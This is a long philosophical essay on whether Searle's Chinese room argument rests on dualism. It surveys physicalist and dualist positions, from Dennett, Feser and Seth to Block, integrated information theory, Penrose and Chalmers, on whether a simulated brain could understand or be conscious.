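Searle has less support for his conclusion that nothing in the memorised water pipes understands Chinese either. He would have to know that the meanings are not represented anywhere in the system, and the clerk cannot tell him this. People cannot introspect most of what their brains do, and the clerk likewise cannot introspect whatever his valve-turning might produce. Searle says that the part of the system that answers in Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another, but his critics deny this. Hauser's objection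 therefore weakens the case against the simulated brain, although it does not challenge the claim that the clerk doesn't understand Chinese.

Even if Searle shares Descartes's assumption that we always notice our own thoughts, that does not make him a dualist, because how well we know our minds is a separate question from what they are made of. A physicalist could think that brains always register their own thoughts. Leibniz was much further from physicalism than Searle is, since he placed perception in a simple substance and not in any machine, yet he thought that we have countless perceptions we never notice.

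In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) returned to the subject and argued instead that Searle's real topic is consciousness. He wrote that Searle never considers whether a system could grasp meanings unconsciously. According to Dennett, Searle presents his argument as being about symbols and their meanings, but people accept it because they find it hard to believe that a machine could be conscious.

The computer scientist Robert Wilensky had made a similar point in his 1980 commentary. Suppose the clerk simulates someone who is anxious about nothing in particular. It is hard to believe that the clerk or the system feels anxious, but this kind of anxiety isn't about anything, so we can't learn anything about intentionality from the example. Wilensky added that he didn't much mind hearing that a computer knows something, but found it far harder to accept that one feels love, rage or pain. Searle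 agreed that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety, but he had chosen understanding because he preferred to attack strong AI where its defenders thought it strongest.

By 1992 Searle had accepted much of Dennett's description of him, but not the criticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying "the ontology of the mind is a first-person ontology", meaning that mental states exist only as somebody's experiences. If that is right, the proper way to study the clerk's mind is to ask what things are like for him. But whether a physicalist can accept a first-person ontology depends on what Searle means by the term, and therefore on his biological naturalism.

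### Causal powers, souls and fluids

In 1980 Dennett also remarked, mocking Searle's comparisons with milk, that Searle could hardly think of intentionality as a marvellous mental fluid. Searle had never specified the brain's causal powers. Searle replied that he did not think of intentionality as a fluid. He wrote that intentional states are states, processes and events, and that the brain both causes them and has them in its own structure. Dennett had also said that he himself understands English and his brain does not. Searle found nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English, and he compared Dennett's statement to claiming, "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't."

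Dennett's 1987 chapter contains a more serious argument, based on a distinction between two kinds of causal power that a brain might have. One is the power to control a body quickly and intelligently. Dennett thinks this power might depend on biochemistry, because other materials might be too slow. A machine made of beer cans that ran the right program a million times too slowly could not steer a body through the world. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. Supercomputers have since passed that rate, but Dennett also argues that if each neuron uses its own molecules to compute when to fire, an electronic model of the neuron might never keep up with it.

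Searle told Dennett in a letter that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and he thinks that a robot with all of them might have no mind. Dennett objects that the power that does matter would then make no difference to anything that others can observe. He asks how Searle knows that every human brain has this power, since the brains of left-handed people might only mimic the real thing. Asking left-handers would not help, because they would give the same answers either way. Dennett concludes that Searle has given biochemistry the same wondrous power that Descartes gave to the immaterial soul.

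Searle has a reasonable answer about left-handers. Their brains consist of the same kinds of cell as his, working in the same way, and similar causes usually have similar effects. This answer doesn't help with silicon or Martians. John Marshall, another commentator in 1980, asked how Searle would recognise a silicon mind without some abstract description of what it had in common with ours. Searle says that we could test whether silicon does the job, for instance by using it to repair a damaged brain. But as Dennett points out, if surgeons opened your head and found silicon chips, this would settle the matter only for you. Searle calls the question empirical, but it is hard to see what public evidence could answer it.

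This is a weakness in Searle's position, but it has little to do with dualism, because a cause can be unknown and still be physical. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, long before chemists isolated vitamin C. He would have been right to say that something in the fruit cured it. Lind's case was stronger than Searle's in one way, because Lind could see whether his patients recovered.

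Searle may not have been positing anything extra when he wrote of the brain's "causal powers". He writes in the abstract of his 1980 paper that any mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. It is trivial if it means that whatever can produce understanding has the power to produce understanding. On that reading, "causal powers" is a label for an unanswered question. Similarly, someone who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to do so hasn't explained the effect, but hasn't claimed that anything non-physical causes it either.

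In his response to the commentators, Searle said he had argued that running a program does not guarantee that a system has the relevant causal powers. He insisted that he had never used those powers as a premise to show that strong AI is false. He admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and added that apparently nobody else did either.

### Biological naturalism

The charge of dualism is hardest to answer when critics direct it at Searle's view that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain, caused by its lower-level processes. In *Problem of consciousness* he calls this a rather simple solution to the mind-body problem. He often compares consciousness to the liquidity of water. No single molecule is liquid, but many molecules moving in a certain way are, and their behaviour explains why.

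Searle thinks philosophers resist this view because they are "reluctant to concede anything that might smack of Cartesianism" (*The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quoted in Jayarava 2016, *Searle on consciousness implications*). He says they worry that admitting the obvious facts about experience would commit them to Descartes's whole metaphysics. Searle wants to accept the facts without the metaphysics. He describes consciousness as a "mental, and therefore physical, property of the brain" (quoted in Willard, *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*), because he holds that mental states are biological and that whatever is biological is physical.

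Many readers thought this was property dualism under another name. Searle answered them in a short 2002 paper, *Why I Am Not a Property Dualist*, translated into Portuguese in 2014 as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*. His answer depends on a distinction between two senses in which one thing can reduce to another.

A phenomenon is *causally* reducible to certain processes if those processes explain all its features and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. It is *ontologically* reducible to them if it is nothing but those processes. Usually the two go together. Once physicists had explained solidity by the way molecules hold together, they could say that solidity is nothing but that arrangement. Searle thinks consciousness is an exception. In his view, brain processes explain it completely, and it adds no causal powers to theirs. But a pain exists only if somebody feels it,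 whereas the firing of a neuron would exist whether or not anybody felt anything. He concludes that consciousness is causally but not ontologically reducible to brain processes.

Property dualists agree with Searle that consciousness is ontologically irreducible. They infer that it is something over and above the brain's physical properties, but Searle rejects this inference. He says they picture the brain giving off consciousness the way a pot of boiling water gives off steam. He thinks consciousness is a condition the brain is in, as being liquid is a condition water is in.

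Searle also rejects the idea that everything in the world is either mental or physical. He thinks there is no interesting answer to whether the points scored in a football game, or the election results in Florida, are mental or physical, because there is one world and people divide it up in different ways for different purposes. In the old vocabulary, he says, "mental" means "not physical", so his own view sounds like a contradiction.

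### Is it property dualism?

According to *Searle and property dualism* (Feser, 2009), Searle says his arguments are correct and do not entail dualism, while his critics say they do entail dualism and are therefore incorrect. Feser thinks the arguments are correct and do entail dualism. He can accept that conclusion because he is himself a dualist, in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

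Sepetyi sides with Feser. He argues that when property dualists call consciousness something "over and above" the brain's physical properties, they mean only that it is ontologically irreducible to them. Searle accepts the irreducibility but rejects the phrase, so the disagreement is about words. In 2007, Searle wrote that there are subjective conscious states "in addition to the neuron firings", though five years earlier he had attributed this kind of talk to property dualists and rejected it.

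Sepetyi also argues that Searle confuses causing something with constituting it. A spark causes a fire and is distinct from it, whereas the molecules of a piston constitute its solidity, so anyone who knew all their positions and how strongly they held together would already know that the piston was solid. Searle says that consciousness is different, because a complete description of the brain from the outside would leave out what its states are like for the person who has them. If so, consciousness differs from solidity and liquidity in the respect on which his comparison depends. McGinn raises the same doubt in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, asking whether thinking is related to neurons as liquidity is to molecules.

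Searle might reply that some questions about whether consciousness is "over and above" the brain are not merely verbal. Some property dualists think the same brain could have existed without consciousness, and he could insist that brains like ours always produce consciousness. But many property dualists could agree with him, since they too think laws of nature tie experiences to brain states.

The critics are right that Searle's view amounts to property dualism. If the brain really has first-person features that no account of its other features would include, they are the kind of property that property dualists believe in. Calling them "physical" because they are biological only broadens the meaning of that word.

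Being a property dualist need not be a serious problem for Searle. Sosa (2001), in *Slouching Towards Dualism*, suggests that Searle "may protest too much his anti-dualism", and that we should perhaps reconsider whether property dualism really conflicts with the scientific picture of the world. Property dualists do not believe in souls that survive death. Their view has a well-known difficulty, but Searle thinks he has escaped it.

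### How could conscious states cause anything?

Suppose that I feel thirsty and reach for a glass of water. Each of these claims looks plausible:

1. My thirst causes my hand to move.
2. The firing of neurons in my brain is enough to cause my hand to move.
3. My thirst is something distinct from the firing of those neurons.
4. If one thing is enough to cause a movement, nothing distinct from it also causes the movement at the same moment, except in rare cases, as when two bullets hit a man at once.

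The four claims cannot all be true. Identity theorists give up the third and say that the thirst is the firing of neurons. Descartes would give up the second, since he thought the soul acts on the brain. Epiphenomenalists give up the first and hold that consciousness is a by-product with no effects. Anyone who gives up the fourth must say that nearly everything we do has two separate causes, each of which would have been enough alone.

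Searle thinks he faces no such choice. He says that a piston's solidity has no powers beyond those of its molecules, but nobody concludes that solidity does nothing, since a piston made of butter wouldn't work. In the same way, thirst can move my hand although it has no powers beyond those of the neurons. Thirst and the neurons are a single system described at two levels, so they don't compete as causes.

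This works for pistons because a piston's solidity just is the behaviour of its molecules, so whatever the molecules do, the solid piston does. Prata (2009), in *Irredutibilidade ontológica versus identidade*, argues that Searle cannot say the same about consciousness. To avoid having two causes, Searle has to treat thirst and the firing of neurons as the same thing under two descriptions, which means rejecting the third claim. But he accepts that claim when he says that consciousness is ontologically irreducible. Prata concludes that biological naturalism is an incoherent mixture of dualism and materialism. He cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's point that only those who identify mental states with physical ones can speak of one cause under two descriptions.

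Sepetyi accepts the diagnosis but thinks Searle is an epiphenomenalist who doesn't admit it. Searle says that events involving both neurons and consciousness have effects. Sepetyi compares this to saying that red hair can lift weights because a red-haired athlete can. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) also concludes that, on Searle's assumptions, consciousness plays no interesting part in causing physical events.

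If Sepetyi is right, the Chinese speaker's conscious understanding of the story makes no difference to the answers she writes down, because her neurons would have produced the same answers without it. Her conscious understanding is also not why she says that she understands Chinese. This is awkward for Searle, who tells us to start from the first-person point of view, because consciousness would have no influence on anything that people report from that point of view.

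*How can Searle avoid property dualism?* offers a possible way out. It starts from the observation that none of us can experience our own brain as a brain. We know our pains by having them, and we know about neurons by looking at other people's brains or at scans of our own. People then mistake this difference in how we know for a difference in what we know. If Searle accepted only the difference in how we know, he could say that a pain is a neural process that its owner also knows by having it. He could then reject the third claim and explain how thirst moves hands.

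On this reading, consciousness would no longer be irreducible in the sense Searle intends. Only our descriptions of it would be irreducible, and most physicalists already accept that describing a pain from the outside does not give anyone the pain. Searle would then hold something close to identity theory. He has to choose between this and property dualism, and his writings support both readings.

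Searle moved further towards dualism in *Rationality in Action* (2001). The book argues that the reasons for a decision do not settle what a person will do, and that we therefore need the notion of a self that makes the decision and is neither the body nor a series of experiences. Searle says that this notion is only formal, like that of the point of view from which we see things. Sepetyi objects that a point of view can be reduced to other things, whereas Searle admits that the self cannot. Sepetyi reads the later Searle as halfway to substance dualism. However, Searle added the self twenty years after the Chinese room, for reasons to do with free choice and not with computers.

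### The dualist who agreed with him

John Eccles, one of the commentators in 1980, was an avowed dualist. He was an Australian neurophysiologist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells signal. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), he and the philosopher Karl Popper had defended dualist interactionism, the view that a non-physical mind and the brain act on each other. Eccles welcomed Searle's attack and wrote that it was "high time that strong AI was discredited". He also pointed out that Searle had not tried to refute dualist interactionism.

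Searle conceded that nothing in his case against strong AI was inconsistent with Eccles's dualism. He said that his paper had other aims and that he was glad they agreed about strong AI. He called his position "monist interactionist", meaning that mental and other biological processes act on one another within a single physical world. In his reply to Hofstadter, Searle advised him to read Eccles, who had correctly seen that Searle rejected dualism.

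Dennett later counted Eccles and the philosopher Roland Puccetti among Searle's chief supporters, and called both modern-day Cartesians. Their support is not evidence that Searle shares their view, because Eccles had a different reason for rejecting strong AI. If thinking requires a non-physical mind, as he believed, a program is not enough for it.

### Would it matter if Searle were a dualist?

Even if Sepetyi and Feser are right that Searle is a property dualist, it doesn't follow that anyone who denies understanding to the simulated brain has to be one. A philosopher can hold a view that his argument doesn't depend on, so we have to look at the premises of Searle's argument to find out whether it depends on dualism.

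The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 1990 version of Searle's argument. Searle argues that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents (their thoughts are about things), and that form alone is not enough for content, so programs are not enough for minds. He then adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. Searle does not claim in any of these premises that anything non-physical exists. Critics most dispute the premise that form is not enough for content, and a physicalist can accept it if she thinks that content also depends on chemistry or on contact with the outside world.

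Someone might accept that premise for a dualist reason, because she cannot see how any physical process could mean anything. That reason would count against brains as much as against computers. Searle instead relies on the example of the clerk, who handles the symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. The example may fail to prove that the whole system understands nothing, but if so, adding a non-physical property to human brains would not repair the argument.

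Maxwell's 1980 commentary is a counterexample to the claim that only dualists can agree with Searle. He thought Searle's central points were exactly right, but he defended a version of identity theory. He said Searle's main argument seemed compatible with that theory, as well as with interactionism and epiphenomenalism. Some dualists also accept that machines could have minds. Chalmers, whom Sepetyi cites as a property dualist, thinks that a computer with the same organisation as a speaker's brain would have the same conscious experiences.

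## Can someone who thinks the mind is wholly physical deny that a simulated brain understands?

A physicalist can, without contradicting herself, deny that a simulated brain understands. She cannot deny that a perfect physical copy of a Chinese speaker, with the same history and surroundings, understands Chinese, but a computer is made of different materials and works differently.

The denial can be consistent without being plausible. Someone could consistently hold that nothing above a certain weight understands anything. To persuade others, a physicalist has to name a physical difference between the brain and the simulation and give a reason to think understanding depends on it. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the difference alone does not show that biology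 is necessary. Most recent proposals for such a difference are about consciousness, and need a further premise before they count against understanding.

### Understanding as a state of neurons

The computer's lack of neurons is enough for identity theorists to deny that it understands. The philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, who developed the theory in the 1950s, held that an experience is a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge.

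Place himself would not have denied on this ground that the computer understands. He applied the theory to sensations and other experiences, but thought that understanding, knowing and believing were dispositions to behave in certain ways. On his view, the simulated brain might understand Chinese but feel nothing. To deny that it understands, a physicalist needs the broader theory that David Armstrong defended in the 1960s, which identifies all mental states with brain states.

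The best-known objection comes from Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very different from ours. If pain is one kind of brain state, humans and octopuses must share that state, which Putnam thought unlikely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale answered in 1999 that this argument compares brains more strictly than it compares pains. Human and octopus pains differ too, and if we describe brains as loosely as we describe pains, the two brains may well have a state in common. This reply helps with the octopus, but an identity theorist who uses it has to explain why her looser description of brain states should not also include states of a computer.

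David Lewis suggested another response in 1980, identifying pain with one physical state in humans and a different one in Martians. A physicalist who follows him still identifies mental states with physical states but gives up denying that a simulated brain understands, because understanding in computers might then be a state of transistors.

The identity theorist also has a weaker case for understanding than for pain. Children who lose the left half of the brain early in life can often learn to speak with the right half, so no particular group of cells seems essential to knowing a language. All Chinese speakers' brains more likely share a pattern of activity. The identity theorist can insist that this pattern counts as understanding only when it occurs in neurons, but she needs a further reason to think so.

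### Life and metabolism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on the way living things make and repair themselves, which computers do not do. A cell constantly rebuilds its own materials and the boundary between itself and its surroundings, whereas a car factory produces cars but not itself. Seth uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

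His reasons for connecting life with experience are roughly these:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. What we consciously perceive is the content of the predictions.
2. Some predictions are about the body itself, such as its heart rate, and the brain uses them to keep the body in working order. Emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, depend on predictions of this kind.
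3. Every living cell also keeps itself in working order, and we can describe this too as reducing prediction error.
4. So the processes behind conscious experience may be inseparable from those that keep living matter alive.

The third step relies on a theory called the free energy principle. To survive, an organism must stay within a small range of possible states, as a fish must stay in water. It cannot directly measure how far it is straying from that range, but it can reduce a quantity called free energy:

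*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the sensory signals *s* under the organism's model of the world, so −ln *p*(*s*) is large when the signals are surprising, as they would be for a fish on land. *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of the signals is from the best possible guess. Because *D* is never negative, *F* is never less than the surprise, and an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps the surprise low.

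But the formula is not specific to living cells, and a program can reduce *F* too. One reader responding to the web post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* thinks that the free energy principle, if correct, makes it more likely that language models are conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is more sympathetic to Seth but also objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

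Seth would answer that in a brain, unlike a computer, what the parts do is hard to separate from what they are. For example, some neurons seem to fire to keep harmful by-products of metabolism from building up. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along fixed connections. These are good reasons to expect a brain to be hard to simulate. But programmers could include equations for the by-products and the gas, and the simulated neurons would then fire when the real ones would, although no gas would spread through the computer. To show that the simulation lacks a mind, Seth would also have to argue that the real chemistry matters for something besides the timing of the firings.

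His view gives much better grounds for denying that a simulated brain is conscious than for denying that it understands. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation may really be intelligent. He says that computers play chess even if they lack a humanlike understanding of the game. A physicalist might try to extend his view to language by arguing that words mean something only to a creature with something at stake, and that a computer does not have to keep itself alive. This argument is more plausible for "food" and "danger" than for "prime number", which people understand although little in their lives depends on it.

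In his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that even the most detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation. He also sees something like a contradiction in the hope of surviving as a very detailed simulation, because if so much detail is needed, things other than computation probably matter too. This does not follow, since the brain's computations might themselves be detailed enough to require such a simulation.

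Seth admits in the essay that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that simulating a brain on present computers is not the same as building a conscious system, but added, "But I might be wrong." Because he does not rule out conscious artefacts that are more like living things, *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes his position as intermediate between functionalism and stricter biological views.

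Even if human consciousness depends on metabolism, other kinds of consciousness might not. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed links between consciousness and biology fail to settle whether a machine could be conscious. He suggests that the question would be settled if consciousness without biological states were impossible, at least under the laws of nature. This thesis is much stronger than the claim that our own experiences are biological, and it needs its own evidence.

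### Rhythms in the brain

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also began with metabolism. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he based subjective experience on cognitive processes within a metabolising organism. In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he proposed a more specific physical difference between brains and computers. Neurons affect particular other neurons through synapses, but brains also have large-scale electrical rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of the two. On this view, an artificial system with such a combination might be conscious without being alive, but it would have to produce the rhythms physically. A computer that simulates a brain updates numbers that represent the rhythms, but its hardware has no such rhythms.

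Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have about 200,000 neurons. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates, so that they could tell from brain recordings which object a fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the experimenters paired the smaller object with light that activated a reward circuit, the flies attended to that object more, and a faster brain rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

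Godfrey-Smith thinks such rhythms would also explain why experience has a certain unity. At any moment, what we see and hear, how our bodies feel and what mood we are in together make up how things feel to us. A brain-wide rhythm that every sense can disturb seems well suited to producing such a state.

However, the experiment connects the rhythms with attention, which is something a brain does. If the rhythms matter because they select one object for further processing, a computer could select objects in some other way. Block has also objected to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights expose our brains to flicker at many frequencies, and that we would expect this flicker to have obvious effects on experience if rhythms mattered so much to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

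He also objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the computer than in the brain, the two systems are not doing exactly the same thing. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and a functionalist who says that the simulation has "the same organisation" needs to say how similar it has to be. This is a fair demand, but understanding does not require the simulation to be very similar. Two Chinese speakers' brains differ by far more than a few milliseconds, and both speakers understand Chinese.

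### Roles and what fills them

Ned Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026, "I'm a physicalist." He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that fills it. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning that they break when hit hard enough, but glass breaks because its molecules are disordered and iron because it has tiny cracks. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block argues that consciousness may depend on how the brain fills its roles as well as on the roles themselves.

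Block suggests that the physical difference lies in how signals travel. A signal usually moves electrically along a neuron and then chemically to the next one, while a computer's signals are electrical throughout. His evidence comes from comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to split off from the rest and whose nervous system is almost entirely electrical at one stage of life. The animals that seem likely to be conscious all descend from a lineage that mixed electrical and chemical signals. This is weak evidence, because chemical synapses are easier to modify through learning, which could explain why the mixed system led to more complex animals. Block calls the idea a speculation.

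He thinks consciousness depends on the mechanism and does not require particular materials. He told Carroll that neurons might work with different ions, or that there might even be "some silicon way of doing it".

Block's argument gives no clear reason to deny that a simulated brain understands. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine can carry out the computations that describe freezing without any liquid turning solid. Block says we do not know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing, and gives each view a probability of 50 per cent. If understanding Chinese is more like reasoning, then someone who accepts everything Block says can allow that the simulated brain understands.

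The blogger SelfAwarePatterns (2025), in *Does consciousness require biology?*, sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's objection to Block's proposal as "Where's the mechanism?" The blogger adds that whatever fills a role has a lower-level role of its own. Chemical signals, for example, make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. If that is how they contribute to consciousness, something else could do the same job, and if they contribute in some other way, Block has to say how. Block replies that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that is not a computation. This may be true, but he would still have to show that consciousness depends on something at that level. Godfrey-Smith similarly does not see how switching between electrical and chemical signals would help to explain experience.

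In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) raises two objections to the view that a machine could match us in behaviour and general mental organisation and yet not be conscious because of its material or its fine-grained workings. First, intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe in many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures built like us were conscious. Once we allow for other materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon. Second, on this view consciousness would no longer have an important psychological role, because two beings might learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well though only one of them was conscious.

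Schwitzgebel accepts that this is possible but thinks it needs an argument. His second objection is even stronger when applied to understanding. We can perhaps imagine that consciousness makes no difference to what anyone does, but this is harder to believe of understanding, since we normally judge whether people understand a story by what they can do with it.

### How a computer's parts are connected

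Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, say the relevant difference is in how the parts of the hardware affect one another. They hold that a system is conscious if, as a whole, it has causal power over itself that its parts do not have separately. They measure this power by finding the cut between the parts that does the least damage. Φ (phi) is a measure of how much that cut would change.

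Suppose a system has two parts, *A* and *B*, each of which is 0 or 1, and at every tick each part copies the other's last value. If we replace the signal from *B* to *A* with a coin toss, *B* no longer controls what *A* does next, and the same is true in the other direction. Every cut makes a difference, so Φ is greater than zero. Suppose instead that *B* copies *A*, but *A* takes its values from outside. *B* never affects *A*, so cutting the influence of *B* on *A* changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Any system whose signals travel in only one direction has a Φ of zero, however complicated it is.

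Brains are full of feedback loops. Ordinary computers have some too, but their parts mostly pass signals to only a few others at a time. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a small computer that simulated a system of four units. The computer reproduced the system's sequence of states but not its causal structure. By their measure, the computer broke up into many small pieces with little integration, and running a different program did not change this.

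So these theorists reject a premise in the argument from organisation, namely that a computer running the right program has the same pattern of causes as the speaker's brain. They think the computer's physical parts would need to have this pattern, and that they don't. On their view, a machine with a physical part for each neuron, connected in the same way, could be conscious. Searle's water pipes might be conscious too if the valves opened one another. But in his version the clerk turns every valve himself, so one pipe affects another only through him.

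The theory is only about consciousness. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could match our intelligence without having our experiences, but a physicalist who agrees may still think that the computer understands Chinese. Tononi and his colleagues are also not standard physicalists. They start from the existence of experience, not of matter, and hold that only conscious beings exist in their own right. A physicalist could perhaps accept their claims about causal structure without accepting their metaphysics.

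The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates, which does nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people will find this at least as hard to believe as the claim that a simulated brain has experiences.

### History and contact with the world

A physicalist can also appeal to facts outside the computer to deny that it understands. Jerry Fodor did this in his commentary on Searle's 1980 paper. He agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for understanding, but thought that symbols could have meaning if they had the right causal connections with things in the world. Searle had imagined a robot with the clerk inside its head, passing symbols between its cameras and its limbs. Fodor replied that this example shows only that a connection through such a clerk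 is the wrong kind.

Searle replied that no such connection would help. However we connected the symbol for egg foo yung with the food, he argued, the clerk would not know what the symbol meant unless he was aware of the connection. That is true of the clerk, but Fodor's claim was about what gives a symbol its meaning in a system, and people can think about food without knowing what connects their brain states with it.

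Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan held that what an inner state represents depends on its history. For Dretske, a state represents something if the system has learned to use it because it carries information about that thing. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on what states of that kind did, for the creature's ancestors or earlier in its own life, that led to their being kept. In 1984 she imagined molecules coming together by accident to form your exact physical double. She thought the double would have no beliefs or hopes, because it would have no history, although it might be conscious just as you are. Her view therefore gives a reason to deny understanding without denying consciousness, the reverse of Seth's and Block's. Dretske later extended his account to experience and accepted that such a double would have no experiences either.

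Many people find it hard to believe that a perfect double of a Chinese speaker, formed by accident, would not understand Chinese. But even someone who accepts that the double would not understand need not deny that the simulated brain does, because the simulation is not an accident. Its programmers copied the brain of a woman who had learned Chinese in the ordinary way, and they copied each connection because of what it did in her. A printed copy of a letter can have the same meaning as the handwritten original, and perhaps the computer's states likewise inherit their meaning from the speaker's. If they do not, we could give the machine a body and let it learn, and in time it would have a history of its own.

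Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, uses facts about meaning to argue for a more sweeping conclusion, that no computer can be conscious. He argues that a computer does not contain the information needed to interpret its voltages as numbers or words, so the meaning of what it computes is always fixed from outside, whereas he takes consciousness to contain meaningful information about the world. He accepts that a brain that only computed could not be conscious either, and infers that ours must do something more. His argument assumes that a state has no meaning unless something decodes it. Fodor, Dretske and Millikan all deny this, since they explain meaning by causes and history.

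### Processes that no program can compute

The arguments so far allow that a program could reproduce the relevant workings of a brain. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he distinguished his view from Searle's. Both believe that physical action in the brain produces awareness, but Searle thinks a computer could simulate this action without being aware, whereas Penrose thinks no computer could properly simulate it.

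He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In simplified form, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that some program *F* produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a mathematician could ever come to know.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if *F* is consistent, there is a true statement *G* that *F* never produces.
3. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent, and therefore that *G* is true.
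4. So she can come to know a truth that *F* does not produce, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose concludes that no program captures mathematical understanding. He looks for the physical explanation in quantum processes, which he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. His argument is directly about understanding, which he thinks requires awareness, so he would deny that a computer simulating a brain has either.

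Most critics reject the third step. A program that captured everything a mathematician could know would be enormously complicated, and she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent. She can prove only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. But *F* can produce that conditional statement too, so she has shown no advantage over the program. The physicist Max Tegmark challenged the proposal about microtubules in 2000. He calculated that the quantum states would last roughly a ten-trillionth of a second, far too short a time to affect a neuron's firing, though Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation.

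Seth's more modest point is that digital computers work in separate steps, so they can only approximate processes that change continuously or involve real randomness, as many brain processes may. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that an approximation is good enough. Brain processes are noisy, so a neuron can behave slightly differently each time it is in the same situation, and a simulation that stays within this range does as well as the brain reliably can. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, and that small differences add up over time. They may, and the simulated speaker would then gradually come to differ from the original, as twins do, but this would not show that it had stopped understanding Chinese.

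According to Schwitzgebel, anyone taking this approach must show both that some ability or form of organisation is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. He points out that the leading scientific candidates, such as making information available throughout a system or monitoring one's own states, look like things a computer could do in principle. The simulated brain raises an additional problem, because its answers match the speaker's by stipulation. Anyone who thinks that no program could produce those answers is rejecting the thought experiment rather than saying what would be true if it happened.

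### A dualist who grants minds to machines

Dualists do not have to deny that machines can have minds, either. Chalmers, a property dualist, thinks we can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours but populated by zombies, which have no consciousness. He concludes that the physical facts alone do not guarantee consciousness. In our world, he says, further laws of nature connect experiences with physical processes.

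This view does not determine whether the laws connect experiences with carbon, metabolism or organisation. Chalmers believes they connect experiences with organisation, which a simulated brain could share. A different dualist could accept Saad's thesis that the laws of nature allow only biological systems to be conscious. In a world without these further laws, neither the simulated brain nor the speaker would have experiences.

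So whether the mind is physical and whether a simulated brain would have one are separate questions, and every combination of answers has had a defender:

| | Denies that a simulated brain would have a mind | Grants that it would have a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicalist** | Seth (denies that it would be conscious) | Dennett |
| **Dualist** | Eccles | Chalmers |

Seth's place in the table relies on Carroll, who says that he, Block and Seth all think the world consists of physical things obeying the laws of physics. Block is not in the table because he is undecided.

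### What philosophers and other people believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers about both the Chinese room and physicalism. About 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand, and 18 per cent that it does. About 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32 per cent towards non-physicalism.

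These figures show that many philosophers must combine physicalism with the denial of understanding. Out of 100 philosophers, 52 are physicalists and 48 are not. Even if all 48 of the others say that the room does not understand, 19 of the 67 who say so must be physicalists:

67 + 52 − 100 = 19

More than a third of the physicalists therefore deny that the room understands, and the proportion could be much higher. At most 18 of the 52 physicalists, about a third, can think that it does. Not everyone who took the survey received the question about the Chinese room, so for this calculation we have to assume that those who answered it were as likely to be physicalists as the rest.

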